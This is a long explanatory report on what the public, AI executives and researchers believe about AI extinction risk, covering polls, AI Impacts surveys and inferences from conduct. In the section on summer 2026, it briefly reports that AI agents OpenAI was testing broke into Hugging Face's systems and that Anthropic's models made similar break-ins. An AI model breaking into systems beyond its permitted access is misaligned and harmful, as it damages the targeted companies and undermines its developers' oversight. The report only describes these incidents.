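# What the public, executives and investors believe about AI extinction risk, and whether private preparation reveals it

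## What the question is and what would count as an answer

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human. For years, the people who argued about its size were mostly AI researchers, philosophers and founders of AI companies, and they argued mostly among themselves. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and posted on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance at over 10% within ten years. Both posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

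Heads of AI companies have quoted numbers of similar size. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both men continue to build AI, and Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market in November 2026. Later that month, Amodei delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks, but wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Some wealthy people in the technology industry also own shelters or remote land, and outsiders often take that property as a sign of what the owners really expect. The central question here is whether anyone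 can infer a rich person's estimate of AI risk from that person's shelter, land or emergency plan.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He announced his departure on Tuesday 8 September in a thread that IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes at length. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

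His claims were narrower than some of the headlines. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and that he feared a future system able to improve itself faster than people can supervise it. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what pressure to win would do later. His claim about other people's beliefs matters more for this report's question than anything he said about the technology. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

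Colleagues backed him publicly. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, and people who think AI might kill everyone have an obvious reason to choose that work, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other staff believe. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found these replies even more shocking than the original post, because former employees had made such claims before.

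The post drew far more views than earlier warnings. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, put its overnight reach at more than 100 million people, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, though one person can account for several views. According to figures Lichtenberg (2026) collected in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days.

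Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had improved. His explanation is partly political timing. By the summer of 2026 many Americans already resented the industry over data centres, and local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter alone. The other part is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong, or that the audience believed him.

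Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. By 11 September, a growing number of American lawmakers wanted new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). In December, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted Hubinger on the Senate floor while arguing for a pause on advanced AI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

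Critics had two main complaints. Forlini objected that Coxon offered the public no idea of what to do. This was somewhat unfair, since he had called for coordination between companies and floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Others suspected that AI companies talk up the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit the firms already in front. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so the suspicion was natural. Coxon responded by telling Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that he had given up his Anthropic equity by leaving before any of it vested. He had been there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six.

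### What the numbers refer to

People have caused confusion by using one number for several different outcomes. Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large-scale harm that some or most people survive, such as an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future. It need not involve any deaths, but many survey teams combine it with extinction in a single question. The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, but its users have never agreed on which catastrophe or by when.

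Even careful readers lose track of which outcome an estimate refers to. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk, has given a figure of 10% to 20%. Axios presents it as his estimate of human extinction, while Lichtenberg presents it as his odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe". Amodei's 25% is for things going really badly, which is not a defined outcome. It would presumably include a future in which a dictator uses AI to rule the world, even though everyone could live through that.

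The same person can honestly give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe, depending on the outcome being estimated. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values) and joined the company's board in September 2026, gave two estimates in a 2023 interview with the *Bankless* podcast. He put the chance of "doom" soon after AI systems reach human level at 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10% to 20%. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported the interview under a headline with the 50% figure, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the lower estimate.

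Christiano listed his guesses separately because people were misinterpreting figures he had given aloud. In his list, "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Time limit | Christiano's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future in some way | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% |
| AI systems take over | None stated, though he expected nearly all of the risk within ten years of powerful AI | 22% |
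| Most humans die, from a takeover or from other upheaval | Ten years after powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Ten years after powerful AI | 11% |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia. No row gives the probability of extinction itself, because Christiano used "most" to mean more than half, so an outcome with three billion survivors would count. His figures show only that his probability of extinction within those ten years was at most 20%.

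The time limit affects the probability as much as the outcome does. Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and Hubinger's began in September 2026. Suppose someone accepts the 20% in the third row and thinks powerful AI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If the danger is the same whenever the technology comes, that person's probability of such a disaster by then is at most 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. It should be lower, because if powerful AI arrived in 2034, for example, most of the dangerous decade would fall after 2036. This person could agree with Christiano on every row and truthfully tell one interviewer 46% and another 8%, if the interviewers asked about different outcomes and time limits.

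### Words and choices

A stated estimate is a probability or level of worry that a person reports when asked. The September episode produced two opposite objections to taking such estimates at face value. Leaders understate their fear in public if Coxon is right, and exaggerate it if the critics are right. Both could be true, of different people or of one person speaking to different audiences. The estimates are also imprecise. Christiano has said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another without having learned anything new. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

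The alternative is to watch what people do. A revealed estimate is a probability that an observer infers from someone's actions, given assumptions about that person's aims, resources and what the actions require them to give up. Economists have used choices as evidence since at least 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases. A choice uses up money, time or reputation, but an answer to a question usually uses up none of these and carries no penalty for being wrong, so vanity, politeness or a wary press office can shift it. In experiments, people commonly say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the experimenter asks for the money.

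Samuelson, however, wanted to infer preferences. Beliefs are harder to infer, because a weak belief combined with a strong desire can lead to the same act as a strong belief combined with a weak desire. Suppose a homeowner pays $2,000 for a barrier that would prevent $40,000 of flood damage. Let *p* be the owner's probability of a flood, *B* the benefit of the barrier if the flood comes, and *c* its cost. The purchase pays on average when *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, so *p* must exceed *c*/*B*, or 5%. This gives only a lower bound on *p*, since owners who think a flood is 6% likely and owners who think it is 60% likely will both buy the barrier.

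To infer even the floor, an observer has to know the person's aims, what the choice costs them, and what it would achieve. If the mortgage lender required the barrier, the purchase isn't evidence of the owner's view of floods. An owner who dreads large losses will buy even at a probability well under 5%. A household on an ordinary income will think before spending $2,000, but a billionaire may spend it without forming any view of *p*. If the barrier is half a metre high and the owner fears a two-metre flood, it won't stop that flood, so the purchase can only reflect a belief about smaller ones.

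Coxon's resignation is a choice of this kind. Giving up unvested shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, because it makes it much less plausible that he was trying to push up Anthropic's valuation for his own gain. But it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was. Nobody outside knows how much the sacrifice mattered to him, and by his own account he at first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore". Someone with a fairly low estimate and a strong dislike of taking part could have done the same. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning but stayed in his job, where he works on the problem. People who publicly agree about the danger can still choose differently because they disagree about what leaving or staying would accomplish.

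The same reasoning helps explain why some company heads warn about AI and still build it. Amodei's stated reasons for continuing are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. A chief executive who cared only about avoiding disaster would stay in the race if they put the probability of disaster at 25% with the company in the race and 27% without it. Another with the same aim would leave if they put it at 2% with the company in the race and 1% without it. The executive who keeps building can therefore be the more worried of the two. But a chief executive may also stay for money or prestige, and an outsider who sees only that the company is still training models can't tell these motives apart.

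### Whose beliefs

"Elite" here covers the heads of AI companies, chief executives of other firms, investors, and the staff of AI laboratories. They have little in common besides influence over the technology or the money behind it. A laboratory researcher may have seen models that the public has not, the chief executive of a retailer probably knows about as much as a newspaper reader, and an investor may have a large financial stake in the answer. The views of Hubinger or Amodei therefore should not be taken to represent the whole group.

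AI researchers in general serve as a comparison group. They understand the technology, most of them neither run an AI company nor own much of one, and survey teams can find them through lists of published authors. If laboratory staff gave much higher estimates than other researchers, the gap might reflect inside knowledge or the kind of person who takes a job at a laboratory. A survey could also test Marks's remark that worry rises with seniority.

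The evidence on what all these people believe is uneven. Pollsters have asked large samples of the public fixed questions, and survey teams have done the same with AI researchers. For executives, investors and laboratory staff, there are fewer surveys and many more remarks in their own words, made in interviews, in company filings and sometimes under oath. Evidence from conduct includes the shelters and land that wealthy people have bought and the reasons they gave. Research on other disasters helps in interpreting those purchases, because investigators could sometimes measure both the fear and the preparation. Evidence from conduct also includes investments, market prices, bets and company decisions, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, where the people involved put money behind a view of the future.

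## Polls of the public

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and by the end of that month at least three American polling teams had asked the public whether AI might harm or destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Politico and Public First, a London research firm, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A few months earlier, a poll for the magazine The Argument had found a much lower number, with 27% of registered voters thinking AI was likely to make humanity extinct, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity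 and don't care* (2026).

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans about AI in the spring and again four months later, in the summer, and published both rounds in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not ask about extinction, but they asked mostly the same people the same questions both times, so the surveys are a good check on whether opinion of AI in general was changing.

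| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 17% positive, 32% equally positive and negative, 42% negative, 9% not sure |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
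| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 18% positive, 35% equally positive and negative, 39% negative, 8% not sure |
| Politico/Public First (The Blaze) | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 37% a lower risk, none or no opinion |
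| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

### Concern, risk and likelihood

The figures of 73%, 63% and 27% are compatible. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 10%. She could easily be very concerned about human survival, since 10% is a huge risk of such an outcome, and so add to Quinnipiac's 73%. She would probably also call the risk moderate or significant, and add to Politico's 63%. But she wouldn't add to The Argument's 27% by calling extinction likely, because most people keep that word for chances above one half.

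Quinnipiac's wording also sets a low bar, because almost anything "could potentially" threaten human survival, and people can survive a threat. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will answer according to how likely they think the outcome is, and others according to how terrible it would be, so a respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be very concerned. None of these results is a probability in percent, and experiments with researchers suggest that the choice of answer scale would have affected such an estimate too.

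People can also worry about human survival without worrying that AI will escape control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So some of the 73% were presumably thinking of terrorists or governments with better weapons, while Coxon was warning about AI systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise.

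Journalists tended to make these results sound stronger. Politico's own summary, that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", fairly describes people who see at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes that sentence, but its headline refers to fear, which the answer options did not mention.

The Argument's 27% is harder to reconcile with a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late October 2025, in which 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to Android Central. Both polls used the word "likely", but one covered all adults and the other only registered voters. "Destroy humanity" can also mean the collapse of civilisation as well as the death of every person.

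The format of the Yahoo poll probably affected the answers too. Respondents judged several dramatic predictions, and a majority accepted each of the four that Android Central lists. 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% must have thought it likely that AI would do that and also destroy humanity. Those views are compatible if the cures come first, but majorities of 53% to 64% suggest that many people will call a striking prediction "somewhat likely" when a pollster puts it to them. Depending on the question, a reasonable estimate of the share of Americans who think extinction likely could be a quarter or a half.

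American answers had varied just as widely in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a YouGov survey that covered nine possible causes of extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults, partly to check YouGov's findings. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI.

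Those 2023 results don't contradict each other either. YouGov's respondents rated each cause separately, and 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities' 4% includes only people who considered AI the most likely cause, not everyone who took the danger seriously. Someone who thought both AI and nuclear war could end humanity, but that nuclear war was more likely to, would be in YouGov's 44% but not in Rethink Priorities' 4%.

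People also mention AI less often when nobody prompts them. Rethink Priorities later asked people in Britain about the causes of human extinction without showing them a list, and 9% named AI. Given a list, 5% of Britons put robots or AI among their three most likely causes in 2016, and the share was 10 points higher in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). More familiar dangers remained prominent in August 2025, when 55% of Americans in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chose nuclear war as one of their three most likely causes, 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic.

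### The same question in six countries

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 adults in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same three days as in the United States. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or saw none. Germans and Spaniards were the least worried.

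Americans stood out mainly for their extreme answers. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries, so the other five must have averaged about 11%. France's total was almost identical to the American one, but Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 12.2% of French adults called destruction almost certain. Another 23.5% saw a significant risk, 26.6% saw a moderate one, and only 6.3% ruled out any danger.

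Across the countries polled, support for pausing the development of more advanced AI ranged from 45% of adults in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In the United States, 48% preferred a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may think, as Amodei does, that a pause wouldn't work. Others may accept the danger for the benefits; nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks.

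### How pollsters found their respondents

The Annenberg surveys use a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random from nearly the whole population and know each person's chance of selection. They can then calculate how far off the result may be by chance, which was about 3.5 percentage points either way in the summer round. Quinnipiac has long drawn its samples by dialling random telephone numbers. Many people refuse to answer such calls, but the pollster still decides whom to approach.

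YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys online. Public First also interviewed people online, and commercial firms normally use opt-in panels for that. The pollsters then give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample, such as older people or those without degrees, but this corrects only for the traits they measure.

Familiarity with AI is one trait that may bias polls about it. In YouGov's 2023 data, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. An online survey panel might well contain too many AI users. If so, it would overstate concern about extinction even after the pollster had corrected for age and education. In Annenberg's summer round, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month, so the group that such a panel could underrepresent is sizable.

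Opt-in panels also attract some people who click through a survey for the reward without reading it. Their answers matter most for unpopular options. If 3% of respondents pick at random, they hardly affect a majority, but they can add noticeably to a group of 5%. Some of the people who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity were probably careless respondents. But such respondents should be about as common in France as in the United States, so they don't easily explain why the American share was higher.

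The better samples support the general finding that Americans are uneasy about AI. The AP-NORC Center, which also uses a probability panel, found in October 2026 that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported. Quinnipiac's poll is the best evidence that most Americans worry about human survival, and that this worry isn't limited to people who volunteer for online surveys. The more precise claims about who thinks extinction is certain or likely depend on weaker samples.

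### Change since 2023

Only repetitions of the same question can show a trend in public fear. YouGov's 46% from April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 don't establish that fear rose sharply, because part of the difference comes from the wording and the sample, and nobody knows how large that part is.

YouGov asked 1,989 adults its question about the end of the human race again in November 2023. The share who were very or somewhat concerned had fallen from 46% to 43%, little more than chance could produce in a sample of that size. The share who were not at all concerned had risen from 17% to 23%, which is less likely to be chance. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were concerned among 1,110 adults who answered the same question in late November and early December 2024. If another firm ran that survey, its panel may account for some of the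 drop. Even so, there is no sign that the public grew steadily more frightened as AI models improved over those two years.

By September 2026 concern had risen again, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Unless concern fell substantially among moderates, the national figure must have been higher than in 2023.

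This divide is smaller in Politico's poll. About 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with about 70% of Kamala Harris's. In both groups, 17% thought it almost certain. Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, while Public First was still interviewing, so the results largely exclude any effect his remark had on his supporters.

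The incidents of summer 2026 are an obvious possible cause of the rise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of that month.

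The repeated surveys give little evidence that these events moved the public as a whole. YouGov's September figures come after the incidents, but the comparison goes back to 2023, so they can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of everything else in between. Conservatives barely changed their answers, despite living through the same summer. The parties were also already divided before the summer. In March 2026 YouGov asked whether "a technology" might end the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. That question was not specifically about AI, so its overall figure of 41% does not belong in the trend.

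Annenberg's summer interviews ended the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, so the survey can serve only as a baseline for what followed. Between spring and summer, the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

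In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from when it asked the same question in March. The Hugging Face attack, the resignations and the warnings all came between the two polls. They may have had no effect on this answer because an attack on a software company, or a disaster that might come in ten years, has little to do with people's daily lives.

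Comparisons over longer periods show attitudes towards AI worsening somewhat. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest drop among young adults. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings. It is too early to say whether that worry will last. In the United States, concern about extinction faded between early 2023 and the end of 2024.

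### Worry and priority

The magazine The Argument asked voters whether they thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and which two issues were most important to them. Only 6% put AI in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and the magazine based its headline that they "don't care" on this result.

If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI highly, about 2% expected it and did rank AI highly. That is roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI highly, so allowing for rounding, they were hardly more likely than voters in general to expect extinction. Most of them were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs or data centres.

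Sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that people do not mean what they tell pollsters. It would be odd for someone who believed that a technology would probably kill their children to rank it below the price of groceries. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. On his account, people do hold the belief but do not yet connect it to anything they would vote on.

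The lack of a deadline may also explain why voters who call extinction likely don't make it their top issue. The Argument and Politico results specify no time frame, and Politico's summary says only "one day". Imagine a voter who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will end humanity, spread evenly over the next two centuries. He would sincerely call extinction likely. But a presidential term covers only a fiftieth of that period, so he would expect about a 1.2% chance of it before the next election. That is still an appalling risk, and a strict calculation might rank it above every other issue, but voters don't choose their issues that way, and this one could understandably think first about his rent.

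Helplessness could also lead voters to rank AI low. A voter may leave AI off her list of priorities because no candidate seems able to do anything about it, or because she expects China to build the technology whatever Congress decides. Climate change may be a precedent. In a 2021 survey, more than half of young people in several countries agreed that humanity was doomed, yet support for Europe's green parties did not surge comparably. None of the polls here asked people why they ranked AI low, so this explanation is plausible but has no direct evidence.

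When pollsters asked directly about AI policy, the public's worry did come with support for safeguards. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said it was very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These answers were as heavily prompted as the worry, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. They do show that people can leave AI out of their top two issues and still care what happens.

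### Whether people mean what they say

Another version of the sceptics' argument is that people answer such questions too readily. YouGov's 2023 survey offers a rough check because it also asked about an alien invasion, which 25% of Americans thought at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. About one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes. Some people will apparently agree that almost anything could end the world, and they inflate the figure for AI. But that figure was 44%, well above the one for aliens and well below the 70% for nuclear weapons, so respondents as a group ranked the dangers in a fairly sensible order.

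People may also use an extinction question to express dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* partly reads Politico's result this way, as a reminder of how deep negative feeling about the technology runs. If that were the main explanation, the people who dislike AI most should also worry most about extinction. The available comparisons suggest otherwise. In Annenberg's summer round, only 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, against 54% of non-users, but in YouGov's 2023 survey regular users were more worried about extinction than others. MarketingProfs likewise found more concern among people who said they knew a great deal about AI (49%) than overall (36%). The surveys come from different years, and younger people use AI more, so I would not rely heavily on this pattern if only one survey showed it.

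Their answers about AI are also fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is none. People making up opinions on the spot would not be that consistent. However, the question was about AI in general, and opinions about extinction could be less stable.

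The public does not seem to be just repeating what AI executives say, either. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of Americans thought the executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. The French gave almost the same answers about laboratory staff. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, more than a tenth must have seen one without being convinced of the executives' sincerity. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that distrust is itself a reason to worry about what they are building.

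Polls offer a little evidence on behaviour. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium in September 2026 that the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said the same. The great majority of those who reported a change had only cut down, and people often describe their own conduct too favourably. In October, half of Britons were still using AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

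People's continued use of chatbots is poor evidence that their worry about extinction is insincere. A person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and does almost nothing to reduce the risk, so someone who is sincerely worried could sensibly keep using it. A worried household's lack of emergency supplies is also poor evidence of insincerity, because tinned food would not help in a disaster that kills everyone.

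## Surveys of AI researchers, and how the question changes the answer

Pollsters mostly ask the public to choose between words such as "concerned" and "likely", but AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers for percentage probabilities in four surveys since 2016. The best known went out in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Many headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but the question covered more than extinction. The 5% figure was the median, so at least half the respondents answered 5% or more, and the mean was about three times as high.

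### Four versions of the question

The survey team expected wording to matter, so they wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each respondent one at random. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so an outcome that killed no one could count.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

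| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

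The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, very close to the real result in the top row. If the most pessimistic researcher halved her answer to 40%, the mean would drop to 12.3% and the median would stay at 5%. The median describes a typical researcher, but an outsider who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean, so it's a mistake to dismiss the mean because a few very high answers raise it.

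The answers also broke a basic rule of probability. Losing control of an advanced AI system is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the mean answer to the question about losing control was 3.2 percentage points higher than the mean for the general question. Chance would rarely produce a gap that size in groups this large, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a specific route to extinction may have made it easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only what would follow.

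This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording, order or answer scale rather than a change in belief. The broader question is an even clearer example, because the same people answered it. Their mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, but their means on the extinction questions ran from 14% to 19%. An extremely bad outcome need not involve extinction or disempowerment, so the 9% should, if anything, have been the larger number. The broader question made respondents divide 100% among good, middling and bad futures, which probably reminded them how many other things could happen.

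Framing changed the researchers' forecasts about the technology even more. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. On the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away when people estimated the year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they estimated the probability for a given year. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of any single figure from their survey.

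### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also gives a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

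The two-point rise in the mean is a better guide to how far opinion moved than the doubling of the median. People asked for a probability tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so the median jumps from one to the other once slightly more than half the group says at least 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% already did, depending on the wording. Some of the rise in the mean could come from a different mix of respondents, since only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 took part, compared with 15% the year before.

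These answers were already 21 months old when they appeared, and they predate the events of the summer of 2026. Portfolio reports that researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably also underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it uses.

Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers on 1–9 October 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic staff. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 8% called it not at all plausible. "Plausible", like the pollsters' "concerned", fits a wide range of probabilities, so these results don't show that researchers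 had become more pessimistic since 2024. Nearly half of the same group expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

### Who answered and who declined

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many reflected the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

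Both objections are reasonable, but the results don't suggest that these features inflated the numbers. Respondents gave the lowest mean of the four when asked to assume superhuman machines, and the highest when asked about the loss of human control, which came closest to specifying a mechanism. If the survey team had described a detailed route to extinction, as van Erven seems to want, the answers might well have been higher. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and the inconsistencies between versions suggest he is right.

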